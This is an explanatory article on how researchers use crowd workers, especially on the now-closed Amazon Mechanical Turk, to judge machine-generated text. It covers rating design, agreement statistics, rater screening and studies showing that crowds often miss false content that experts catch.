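# Crowdsourced human evaluation of generated text: majority votes, Fleiss' kappa and the limits of BLEURT

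## How people are asked to judge generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer program has written and record how good it is. The program today is usually a language model, which learns from a large body of text to produce more of it, and its output may be a translation, a summary, a story or the answer to a question. Researchers use the judgments to compare systems and to check the automatic scores they would often rather use because those cost far less. From the late 2000s, many research groups hired their readers online, from among people who do small tasks for small payments. The best-known place to find them was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026, though the methods developed there are still in use.

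### From one explanation to a published figure

Suppose a research group has built a system that answers science questions and explains its answers. Someone asks whether graphite, the material in pencil leads, conducts electricity. The system replies, "Yes. All metals conduct electricity, and graphite is a metal, so graphite conducts electricity." The group wants to know how often the system's explanations are correct.

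An item is a piece of generated text plus the context people need to judge it, in this case the explanation and the question it answers. Raters are the people who judge items, and crowd workers are raters whom researchers recruit through an online marketplace. The criterion is the quality that raters judge, which here is correctness. Raters see the question "Is this explanation correct?" and answer yes or no.

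Raters may interpret the same question differently, with one judging the answer and another the reason given for it. The questions in published studies are often just as unclear. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count of 478 rating questions from earlier papers. In 279 of them, the researchers had not defined the criterion. Different groups used "fluency" to mean 15 separate criteria.

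Five workers read the graphite item without seeing each other's answers. Four say yes and one says no. A majority vote gives an item the label that more than half of its raters chose, so this one is labeled correct. The group does the same for 100 items, the median size of such a study in a survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite. If 72 of the 100 are labeled correct, the group reports a score of 72% in the results table, next to the score of a rival system.

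The group also reports how much the raters agreed. Five raters make ten pairs. On the graphite item, the four who said yes form six agreeing pairs, and the dissenter disagrees with each of them, so the share of agreeing pairs is 0.6. The observed agreement is the average of this share over all items. Raters answering at random would also agree some of the time, and Fleiss' kappa is the usual correction for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is complete.

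One person rejected the graphite explanation, but the 72% figure does not show this. That person may have clicked carelessly or known something about graphite.

### Why there is no answer key

Many computer programs can be evaluated without human raters. If a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs, each photograph has one right label and a script can count the errors. But a question that calls for an explanation can have good answers that are worded very differently. For example, these are both good answers to the question above, though they have very few words in common: "Graphite conducts because some of its electrons can move freely along its layers" and "It does: each carbon atom bonds to only three neighbours, which leaves one electron mobile."

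Automatic scoring usually compares generated text with a reference, a model answer most often written by a person. In *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) note that most datasets supply only one reference per item. A program that counts shared words will then give a low score to a text that means the same thing in different words, even where human readers accept it. More references help, but Gehrmann and colleagues argue that no limited set can cover the range of good outputs, and that the comparison becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended.

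Automatic scores are attractive because human evaluation can be slow and expensive. One careful protocol that Gehrmann and colleagues describe for checking the accuracy of generated texts took a rater 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30 for each 300-word text. A team testing dozens of versions of a model cannot pay that every time. A similarity metric, a program that scores a generated text by its likeness to a reference, takes moments and costs almost nothing. The oldest widely used similarity metrics count overlapping words, while BLEURT, from 2020, is a language model trained to predict human ratings. In the papers from 2017 to 2023 that Becker and colleagues tallied, the word-overlap metric BLEU appeared in 69 and BLEURT in four. Many groups now also use a model judge, a language model that rates text in place of a person.

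Automatic metrics still depend on human raters. Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, and they also train some metrics, such as BLEURT, on human ratings. If the raters made systematic errors, the metric can reproduce them and still look accurate when researchers test it against the same kind of rating.

Researchers can also judge a text by what people can do with it. For example, they could have students read a generated explanation and then ask them which of several materials would complete a circuit. This is called extrinsic evaluation, while intrinsic evaluation scores the text by itself. Extrinsic studies come closer to what users care about, but each task needs a new study design. A 2015 count cited by Gehrmann and colleagues found that about 75% of published systems had intrinsic evaluations, and that the share was rising.

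### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon announced Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005 as a way for a computer program to give a person a task and get the result back (Amazon, 2005). It called this "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the service is named after a chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, which beat nearly everyone and had a chess master hidden inside.

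On the marketplace, a requester was the company, organisation or person who posted work, and a worker was someone who did it. Work was divided into Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, which were small self-contained jobs such as naming the colour of a car in a photograph. When a worker accepted a HIT, the system created an assignment that belonged to that worker alone. Requesters could set how many workers might complete the same HIT, and Amazon recommended using more than one both to check quality and for questions on which opinions differ. Researchers who study generated text relied on this setting, because a HIT holding one item, with five assignments, gave five separate ratings.

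Workers chose their own jobs from a list showing each task's title, description, payment and time limit. Many previewed a task before accepting it, and Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip it if the pay looked poor for the effort. The raters in a study were therefore whoever was looking at the time, qualified and willing to work at that price. The same five people did not have to rate every item, so one worker might rate 80 of the 100 items and another only two.

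Afterwards the requester approved each piece of work, which released the payment, or rejected it. Requesters could reject work that seemed wrong or ignored the instructions. If they didn't decide within 30 days, the system approved the work automatically. A worker's approval rate was the percentage of their submitted assignments that requesters had approved.

Requesters could then use that rate, and other "qualifications", to restrict who saw a task. Amazon's *Managing qualification types* gives a minimum approval rate of 95% as an example. But according to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a technical reference for these filters, every worker with fewer than 100 submitted assignments had a rate of 100%, so a newcomer passed any threshold unless the requester also required a minimum number of approved tasks. Location came from the mailing address the worker supplied. "Masters" status went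 to workers whom Amazon's statistical models identified as producing consistently good results across many requesters. A requester could also write a test with an answer key and admit only those who passed. Only such a test could check whether workers were able to evaluate explanations, since they could earn a perfect approval rate on unrelated tasks such as transcribing receipts.

The requester also set the pay. According to Amazon's *Pricing* page, Amazon added a 20% fee, plus another 20% for any HIT with ten or more assignments. At ten cents a rating, the graphite study, with 100 items and five raters per item, would have cost $60, including $50 for the workers. With ten raters per item, it would have cost $140.

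Ten cents is a plausible figure. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, typical tasks pay a few cents each. Kauffman (2026), who lived on this work after an illness made working from home necessary, says in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines but that the work was typically underpaid. Paying per task can also affect the data, because a person who spends ten seconds on an explanation earns six times as much per hour as one who spends a minute, provided the requester approves both.

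### The closure, and where researchers recruit now

Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, announced the full closure on 25 August and shut the marketplace on 30 September. The only reason it gave was an unspecified "assessment". Krista Pawloski, a worker and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it and rivals appeared. The Next Web also cites a 2023 Swiss study that found up to 46% of the workers were using AI models to do their tasks, which is a problem for anyone paying for human judgment.

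The closure also affected two other Amazon services that could use Mechanical Turk's workers: SageMaker Ground Truth, which helps companies label training data, and Augmented AI, which sends material to people for review. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), neither has offered that option since 30 September. Existing Ground Truth customers can still use an outside vendor or their own staff, though Amazon also closed that service to new customers in July. Researchers who need records of old studies can access their transaction history until 28 January 2027.

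Amazon named no official replacement for Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Universities have left the choice to their researchers. In *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, Lee (2026) told University of Nebraska investigators to plan their own transition and file the change with the university's ethics board. The University of Waterloo's *Use of crowdsourcing services and other online panels* lists platforms its researchers already use, including Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and SurveyMonkey.

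Two of these have tried to attract Mechanical Turk's academic users. CloudResearch sold software that ran on top of Mechanical Turk for a decade, and announced the end of that product before Amazon announced the end of the marketplace. According to its *Connect* (2026) page, the company now offers its own pool of participants, with screening in every study, and accepts old Mechanical Turk task templates after small changes. Researchers can still request several independent reviews of each item, so they can use the design of the graphite study unchanged. Prolific, a British company, was set up for academic research and reports more than 200,000 active participants. Gordon (2026), writing for the company in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, says that it admits 13% of the people on its waiting list and that 55% of those admitted pass its checks, which is about 7% of the waiting list.

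Gordon, a competitor, complains that Mechanical Turk left the vetting of participants almost entirely to researchers. Amazon's own documentation largely supports this, since each requester chose the filters and wrote the tests. The newer platforms do more of the vetting themselves, but they mostly check that participants are real and attentive, not whether they can tell if an explanation is right.

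### Agreement, truth and sound reasoning

Graphite is a form of carbon. It is not a metal, and the explanation that four out of five raters approved is wrong.

If the fifth rater had also said yes, and a second group of five had said yes a week later, the measurement would have high reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated with other raters. On this item it would have no measurement validity, the degree to which it captures the quality the researchers want to measure. They wanted to know whether the explanation was correct, and all ten raters would have given the wrong answer. Even diligent raters could make this mistake, because graphite is grey and shiny and does conduct electricity, and the sentence reads well. The agreement statistic would be the same whether the raters shared a mistake or correct knowledge.

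Low reliability is a problem because, if raters split evenly on most items, an item's label depends on who happened to rate it. But disagreement does not always mean that a rater made a mistake. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that readers may disagree even about grammar because they speak different dialects.

The word "valid" also has a meaning from logic, which applies to the explanation rather than the measurement. A reasoning step is valid if its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were true. The graphite explanation has two premises, that all metals conduct electricity and that graphite is a metal. It follows from these that graphite conducts electricity, so the step is valid. Reasoning is sound if every step is valid and every premise is true. Graphite is not a metal, so this reasoning is unsound, even though its conclusion is true.

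Rearranging the same statements gives the opposite fault, an invalid step from true premises. All metals conduct electricity; graphite conducts electricity; therefore graphite is a metal. The conclusion doesn't follow, because things other than metals can conduct. Replacing graphite with copper in the original explanation makes the reasoning sound.

When asked "Is this explanation correct?", the five raters could check three different things. Raters who check only the final answer, or only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, will pass the graphite explanation. Only a rater who also checks the premises, and knows what graphite is made of, has grounds to fail it. Under a majority vote, at least three of the five raters must fail the explanation for it to be rejected.

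## Designing the rating task

Raters asked "Is this explanation correct?" could check the answer, the logic or the facts of the graphite explanation. Researchers can prevent much of this confusion through how they word the task and whom they allow to do it.

### Wording the criterion

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the 478 rating questions that Gehrmann and colleagues cite. It reviews 165 papers with human evaluations, published at two text generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers used 204 names for the qualities that raters judged, which Howcroft and colleagues reduced to 71 distinct criteria. "Correctness" alone had four meanings, including whether a text's content matched the system's input and whether its form did. Grammaticality came up 39 times, but only eight of the 478 questions tested the content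 against something outside the input and the text, which is roughly what it takes to ask whether an explanation is true.

In 311 of the 478 cases, the paper did not give the question that raters saw. Howcroft and colleagues had to infer the criterion from the rest of the paper, and they often inferred different things. Nine of them independently labeled the same ten papers and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Alpha for the criterion was 0.12. It rose to 0.19 when they worked in pairs and settled their differences first.

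Fifty of the questions combined two or more criteria, for example by asking how grammatical and readable a text was. If a text is grammatical but hard to follow, one rater may score the grammar and another the readability, and the researchers can't tell which criterion each rater used. Howcroft and colleagues recommend a separate question for each criterion.

A scoring guide can mix criteria in the same way. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which systems had to explain why a statement such as "John put an elephant into the fridge" makes no sense. Workers scored each explanation from 0 to 3. They gave a 0 to explanations that were ungrammatical, incomprehensible or irrelevant, a 1 to those that merely negated or reworded the statement, a 2 to those that were relevant and appropriate, perhaps with small flaws, and a 3 to solid explanations.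 An explanation such as "An elephant would melt in the fridge" is grammatical and relevant but false, and none of the four descriptions clearly covers it.

### Scores, choices and scales

Researchers can ask raters to score each text or to choose between two. Howcroft and colleagues counted 207 evaluations that scored texts one at a time and 72 that compared them. Scores let researchers report how many explanations are correct, but one rater's 4 may be a stricter rater's 3. A choice largely avoids this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same text. However, it doesn't show whether either text is any good, since the rater must pick one even if both explanations call graphite a metal.

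*TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) asked workers to choose between two replies to a person seeking advice on Reddit, one written by a language model and the other voted highest by Reddit users. Three workers judged each pair and the majority decided. Replies from T5, a Google model, won 14.5% of 200 comparisons. A model whose advice was as helpful as the top-voted reply would have won 50%. Reddit's second-ranked reply, included as a check, won 41%, so T5 fell well short of ordinary good human advice as well as the best reply.

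After choosing a reply, each worker also rated the losing one as slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous, which gave the researchers some of the information that a choice alone leaves out. About 3% of T5's replies were rated dangerous, compared with 10% for GPT-3, a larger model that the researchers could not train for the task.

A longer scale lets raters record finer differences, but it also gives them more ways to disagree. Two people who would both have answered "yes" to a yes/no question may score a text 7 and 8 out of 10, and a statistic that ignores the order of the scores counts this as the same disagreement as 1 and 10. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) asked selected workers to score from 1 to 10 how well a summary captured the important points of an article. Alpha was only 0.40, and they suggest that the long scale was partly responsible. They did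 not repeat the task with a shorter scale, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The criterion was also very subjective. Three researchers who did the same task agreed with each other less than the best-matched workers did.

Averaging the scores can hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues gave each system the mean of 300 scores, from three workers on each of 100 explanations. An explanation with scores of 3, 3 and 0 gets a mean of 2, and so does one with three 2s. Two workers found the first explanation solid, while the third found it unintelligible or irrelevant. Researchers can show such disagreement by publishing the individual scores.

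### Context, order and hidden authorship

Raters need enough context to apply the criterion. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States about how researchers set up tasks. Workers often found subjective ratings confusing. For such questions, 69% said it would have helped to know the purpose of the question, and 50% wanted more context. But more context can also increase disagreement, as it did in earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, presumably because it gave readers more to interpret.

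The kind of context raters see can change what they measure. In another task, Zhang and colleagues showed workers a reference summary and asked how much of its information appeared in a generated one. This question measures overlap, so workers can answer it correctly without knowing whether either summary is true. For the graphite explanation, a short note on what graphite is made of would let raters check the false premise.

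Order could affect ratings if people improve with practice, tire, or judge each text against the one before. The evidence suggests that practice has little effect over short sessions. In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) showed workers news articles one sentence at a time. A person had begun each article and a language model had continued it, and the workers had to spot where the model took over. They were told the right answer after every article but improved little or not at all over ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues dropped each worker's first two batches of ratings and found that agreement hardly changed. Neither study tested whether order can favour one system over another. Shuffling the items separately for each rater is easy and spreads any such effect evenly across systems.

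Raters should also not know which system wrote a text, since they may mark down anything they believe a machine wrote. Removing the label is not always enough, because the text itself can reveal its source. GPT-3's advice sometimes included stray web-page text such as "Submit Reply Delete", which Zellers and colleagues deleted automatically where they could. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, evaluated models that printed a placeholder for words outside their vocabulary, so they told workers to treat it as a rare but suitable word. Neither group measured how much difference hiding the author made.

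### Instructions and pay

Of the workers Huang and colleagues surveyed, 32% said the difficulty of understanding a task affected how much effort they put in, and 26% said it affected whether they started. One complained that requesters who give examples "only provide super basic, obvious examples". Easy examples help little with the graphite explanation, where raters need to see a text that reads well and reaches a true conclusion but still fails. Zhang and colleagues gave good and bad examples for each criterion, then had workers summarise the instructions in their own words before rating anything.

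Pay affects who takes a task and how fast they work. The median worker in the survey would not work for less than $12 an hour. Some also warned that very high pay attracts spammers, and that honest workers then rush to finish before the tasks run out. Huang and colleagues recommend paying about $15 an hour and spending any extra money on bonuses. The evidence on pay comes from the workers' own accounts, collected from whoever saw the survey first, and not from an experiment with different rates.

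Zellers and colleagues paid at least $15 an hour. Three judgments of one pair cost them $1.86 in total, which came to about $400 for each model. Hashimoto and colleagues paid $1 for a batch of 25 sentences. To earn $15 an hour at that rate, a worker would have to finish the batch in four minutes, at under ten seconds a sentence. That may be enough time to judge whether a headline sounds normal, which was their question, but it is not enough to check an argument.

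### Four designs compared

| Study | What a rater does | Texts rated | Raters per text | What researchers do with the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zellers and colleagues | Chooses the more helpful of two replies | 200 per model | 3 | Majority vote |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores an explanation from 0 to 3 | 100 per system | 3 | Mean |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Scores how typical a sentence is, from 0 to 5 | 100 human, 100 generated | 20 | Mean |
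| Dugan and colleagues | Finds where machine-written text begins | 3,244 ratings in all | Varied | Compare each guess with the true answer |

Only Dugan and colleagues could measure how accurate their raters were, because they knew where each machine-written passage began. The other three groups could measure only how far raters agreed with one another or with an outside standard, such as Reddit votes.

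Zellers and colleagues used few raters and selected them with an exam, while Hashimoto and colleagues used many raters with light screening. Their method, HUSE, combines a model's probability for a sentence with people's ratings of how typical the sentence is. They admitted any US worker with an approval rate above 95% and more than 50 approved tasks, collected 20 ratings per sentence and averaged them. On inspection, up to 20% of the data seemed to be of low quality, but they argued that the noise was unrelated to the sentence being rated and that honest answers outweighed it.

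This argument works when researchers only want to compare sentences. Suppose a fifth of the ratings are random, with an average of 2.5. A sentence that honest raters would score at 4.5 then gets 4.1, and one they would score at 1.5 gets 1.7. The gap shrinks from 3.0 to 2.4, but the better sentence still scores higher. Random ratings are a bigger problem when researchers want an absolute figure, such as the percentage of explanations that are sound, because they pull a yes-or-no result towards 50%.

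### Screening the raters

Approval rates are a weak filter. Zhang and colleagues admitted only workers with a rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks, and 62 of the first 200 still failed an attention check. Huang and colleagues required a 97% rate and discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. A strict threshold also favours workers with long histories over careful ones. A worker with two rejections in 150 tasks falls below 99%, while one with 100 rejections in 10,000 tasks still passes.

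The filter still has some use. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jonathan Kummerfeld in which response quality dropped significantly below thresholds of a 99% approval rate and about 2,500 approved tasks. Huang and colleagues recommend 98%, which was also the median of the rates workers considered reasonable. They advise against requiring Amazon's "Masters" status, since workers reported that Amazon had stopped granting it in 2019.

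Qualification tests have a much larger effect on agreement. Zhang and colleagues had their 200 workers judge three summaries on six criteria and compared the workers' answers with their own. 26 people did well enough to continue, and 12 of those completed a second stage of about an hour. Eight of the 12 finished a final task, rating how much information two summaries shared. These eight had an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had passed only the approval and location filters.

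Higher agreement did not clearly make the ratings more accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers tended to agree or disagree with the experts. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts'. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their screening does not guarantee correctness and that researchers may need to test for it separately.

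The pass mark can also change a study's headline result. Zellers and colleagues ran their evaluation twice. In February 2020, with 22 workers and a stricter exam, T5 won 9.0% of its contests. In the autumn, with 31 workers and a looser exam, it won 14.5%. They suspect the second group made more random errors, which would raise a low score because a person choosing at random picks the machine half the time. But the requests for advice also differed, and the results' margins of error overlap.

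An attention check catches people who are not reading. Dugan and colleagues made one article in ten a check, with text telling the worker to answer "human-written" at every step, and about a quarter of their 200 workers failed. Removing those workers left 1,848 of the 3,244 ratings but barely changed agreement. The share of rater pairs who picked the same sentence rose from 18.3% to 18.6%. Zhang and colleagues saw a bigger change in their qualification task, where excluding workers who failed the check raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. The results probably differ because Dugan and colleagues' task, RoFT, was very hard. Even workers who passed the check found the exact sentence only 16% of the time, and attentive people who are guessing will disagree about as much as careless ones.

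Minimum reading times have done little good. In a survey by Huang and colleagues, 42% of workers said they spend the extra time on other things. Zhang and colleagues instead filtered unscreened workers afterwards, keeping only those who had spent at least as long as a typical reader would need and had completed three or more batches. This left 25 of the 276 workers, and agreement stayed almost the same. Timing records were more useful for investigating individual workers. One screened worker, whose scores matched nobody else's, had often submitted ratings in less time than it takes to read the article. Removing that worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

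Researchers can also use statistics to discard unreliable raters after collecting the data. Zhang and colleagues tried MACE, a program that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. At its strictest setting, alpha reached 0.75, but only 18 of the 30 batches still had any ratings, with an average of 1.2 workers on each. If researchers keep raters partly because they agree with others, high agreement among them is weak evidence that the task was clear.

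A cap on the number of ratings per worker stops one person's reading of the criterion from dominating the results. In the February round of TuringAdvice, two workers supplied over 10% of the data. But a cap that is too low leaves too few ratings to check whether a worker is reliable. Zhang and colleagues needed eight batches from a worker, or 32 ratings, to tell that person's scores from random noise. None of these studies tested a cap directly, so the right figure is a matter of judgment.

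### Repeating a published evaluation

If a design is sound and the paper describes it fully, another group should be able to repeat it and get a similar result. In *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) argued that reporting standards were so poor that readers generally could not tell which evaluations were comparable, or which should give similar results on the same texts. Belz went on to organise repeat studies as a shared task, in which several research groups work on a common problem. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports on the fourth round since 2021.

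Anyone repeating an older study is likely to lack basic information. For 311 of the evaluations that Howcroft and colleagues examined, the paper omits the question that raters saw, so a new group must get it from the original researchers or guess. Howcroft and colleagues therefore list the minimum that a paper should report, including the name and definition of each criterion, the type of scale, and the exact instructions and questions. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) turns this kind of list into a mostly multiple-choice form that researchers fill in for each experiment.

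Repeating a fully described rating task can produce similar results. Zhang and colleagues ran their final task again with eight workers recruited through CloudResearch and got an alpha of 0.51, against 0.53 for their own recruits. The two groups' scores also correlated significantly. However, the same team ran both rounds with the same materials, which is an easier test than a repeat by other researchers. Neither group's ratings were clearly related to the experts', so the result supports the reliability of the ratings more than their validity.

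### A specification for rating soundness

Suppose the research group with the graphite explanation wants to know how many of 100 explanations are sound. It can avoid the word "sound" altogether and ask about premises and steps separately. Before the study, a researcher splits each explanation into numbered statements and marks which are premises and which are conclusions. Raters see the original question, the numbered explanation and a short sheet of background facts, which a subject expert has written without seeing the system's answer. They then answer two kinds of question:

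1. For each premise: "Is this statement true?"
2. For each conclusion: "If the statements it rests on were all true, would it have to be true?"

Raters answer each question with yes, no or "I can't tell", so they don't have to guess when they don't know. For the graphite explanation, a careful rater would answer no only for "Graphite is a metal". The researchers take a majority vote on each question and count an explanation as sound only if every majority answer is yes. From the votes, they can see that the graphite explanation failed on a premise.

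The instructions include three worked examples from another subject, all with true conclusions. One has a false premise ("All birds lay eggs, and turtles are birds, so turtles lay eggs"), one has an invalid step ("All birds lay eggs, and penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds") and one is sound ("All birds lay eggs, and penguins are birds, so penguins lay eggs").

Prospective raters take a paid test on a dozen explanations, including several with true conclusions and bad reasoning, and the researchers mark it against an expert's answers. During the study, the researchers mix in ten more explanations with known answers so they can report the raters' accuracy as well as their agreement. Each rater sees the items in a random order, with nothing to show which system wrote them, and rates no more than 40. The researchers record how long raters take but set no minimum time.

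If an explanation takes three minutes, $15 an hour comes to 75 cents a rating. With five raters for each of the 110 explanations, the ratings cost about $410 before platform fees. The cap means the group needs at least 14 raters. If 13% of candidates pass, as in the first stage of the study by Zhang and colleagues, the group must test about 108 people, which costs another $810 at half an hour each. Testing is the most expensive part of the plan, but a group that expects to run more studies can keep a list of who passed and invite them back.

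## What crowd workers can and cannot judge

The plan above depends on finding crowd workers who can tell a true premise from a false one. Many researchers doubt that untrained workers can do this. A common view is that they judge the form of a text (its grammar, fluency and style) better than its content (whether it is true, logical or useful), because judging content may take careful reading or knowledge that isn't on the page. If this view is right, crowds will tend to accept explanations like the graphite one, which is well written but false.

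### What untrained readers notice

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to read five stories, news articles or recipes each and guess whether a person or a language model had written each one. For half of the workers, the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and for the other half they came from its much larger successor, GPT-3. The GPT-2 group guessed right 57.9% of the time, and the GPT-3 group did so 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance.

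Workers also explained their guesses, and Clark and colleagues sorted 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group. About 47% of the points were about form, most often spelling, grammar and punctuation, and 25% were about content. The rest were about what machines can or cannot do. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others took them as a sign of a machine. Many underestimated how well a machine could write, and two thirds of the group's guesses were "human".

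The researchers then tried three short forms of training on 1,170 new workers. Accuracy was 52% after written advice to look for things like repetition and false statements, 53% after practice at picking the machine's text from a pair, and 55% after three practice rounds on single texts. Only the last was a statistically significant improvement, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Those three rounds changed what workers looked at much more than how accurately they guessed, doubling the share of points about content to 50%.

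Guessing who wrote a text is different from judging how good it is. If GPT-3's recipe is as good as a person's, workers who can't tell the two apart have not misjudged either. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what untrained readers notice, but weak evidence of how well they judge quality. It is also five years old, and newer models make very few language errors, so grammar is now an even poorer guide to the quality of their texts.

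### Comparing workers with teachers and translators

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tests how well crowd workers judge short stories by comparing their ratings with those of English teachers. Reddit users wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2 wrote another 200 from the same prompts. Three teachers rated every story from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and three workers rated each story on the same scale. Some workers saw one story at a time, while others saw the human and machine stories for a prompt side by side. The table gives the average scores, with the human stories first. The ranges in the second column come from three runs on different days, each with new workers.

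| Criterion | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, side by side | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 vs 3.94 | 3.83 vs 3.82 | 4.50 vs 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 vs 3.82 | 3.83 vs 3.39 | 4.38 vs 3.73 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46–3.71 vs 3.44 | 3.49 vs 2.70 | 3.82 vs 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 vs 3.42 | 3.48 vs 2.99 | 3.69 vs 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time gave GPT-2's stories nearly the same scores as those by human writers. The teachers also rated the human and GPT-2 stories separately, a week apart, and did not know that a machine had written the second set. They rated GPT-2's grammar as highly as the human writers', but marked its stories down heavily for coherence and relevance. So far, these results fit the view that crowds miss problems of content.

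Workers who could compare the two stories side by side rated GPT-2's 0.79 points lower than the human one for relevance. The gap was smaller than the teachers' 1.28, but it shows that these workers could tell when a story had wandered from its prompt. Without the comparison, workers had lacked a sense of what a 2 or a 4 should look like. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most workers rated only one or two. Many workers also hurried. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent under 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human-written ones.

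The workers were not especially good at judging form either. Their alpha for grammar ranged from −0.03 to 0.21, even with the usual filters on location and past work. The teachers did no better, with an alpha of 0.19 for the human stories and 0.00 for GPT-2's. One cause was slang, which one teacher marked down as incorrect and another accepted because it suited the story.

Translation offers a stricter test, because a professional can check each sentence against the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) had professional translators re-examine entries from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The translators marked up to five errors in each short segment of text. A major error usually added five penalty points and a minor one added one. In the original Chinese-to-English contest, crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation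 last of nine. The translators ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation, with 3.62 penalty points per segment against 5.03 for the best machine.

The two groups had done different tasks, however. The competition's crowd workers compared each entry with a reference translation and never saw the Chinese. Freitag and colleagues therefore also had new crowd workers and other professionals score the translations against the original, on the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals again ranked the two human translations in the top two places. The crowd ranked a machine translation first and the human translations second and seventh. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten translations, the crowd ranked 18 in the opposite order from the error counts.

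From English to German, the crowd reversed only four pairs and ranked two human translations first and second. Its main mistake was ranking a third human translation fifth, when the professional translators ranked it third. The writers of that translation had deliberately paraphrased as much as possible. The raters in the original English-to-German contest were researchers and translators, but their ranking reversed 16 pairs. They had supplied less than half a rating per segment, often on different documents for different systems, so the crowd, with a better study design, came closer to the professional ranking than this more expert group did. Chance may also partly explain the crowd's poor result for Chinese, since each segment got one crowd rating and three professional ones.

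The professionals' ranking depended mostly on content, since counting only meaning errors ranks the systems in almost the same order as counting all errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd evaluation of translation used older, weaker systems. Workers can easily spot a garbled sentence, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is much harder to catch, and such sentences make up a larger share of errors as systems improve.

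### False facts and bad grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) planted errors of both kinds and checked which ones raters penalised. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of its answers to 40 general questions. When the question was how to deal with stress, the version with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and at least five hours of Netflix.

A group of 377 Mechanical Turk workers compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling a tie. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Sides with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a side with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

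| Version of the answer | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

The experts' ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with major factual errors 83% of the time. The workers' ratings imply only 59%, even though each worker had a success rate of at least 99% on earlier tasks and had to wait 20 seconds before answering.

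The crowd workers in *Style Over Substance* cared more about length than style. They rated a long answer full of major errors 55 points above a correct one half as long. They rated answers with major factual errors only ten points above those with grammatical mistakes, which is close to a tie, so the paper's title overstates how much they cared about style. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, workers rated short answers with major factual errors almost level with short correct ones, at 955 and 963. When asked about language, both workers and experts struggled to recognise spelling and grammatical mistakes.

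The common view is right that untrained workers pay more attention to form and often miss false statements. But neither this experiment nor the one with the teachers shows that they judge form accurately.

### Where crowds do well

Workers can check facts if the facts are in front of them. In *Logic2Text*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed workers a data table and a sentence about it, such as a claim about which country joined OPEC last, and asked whether the table supported the sentence. Three workers judged each sentence. They accepted 98.1% of the sentences written by people, 82.4% of those from GPT-2 and 65.1% of those from a model without GPT-2's prior training. Other workers had already checked the human sentences when the researchers built the dataset, so careful raters should accept nearly all of them. No expert checked the machine-generated sentences, so the workers' accuracy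 on those is unknown.

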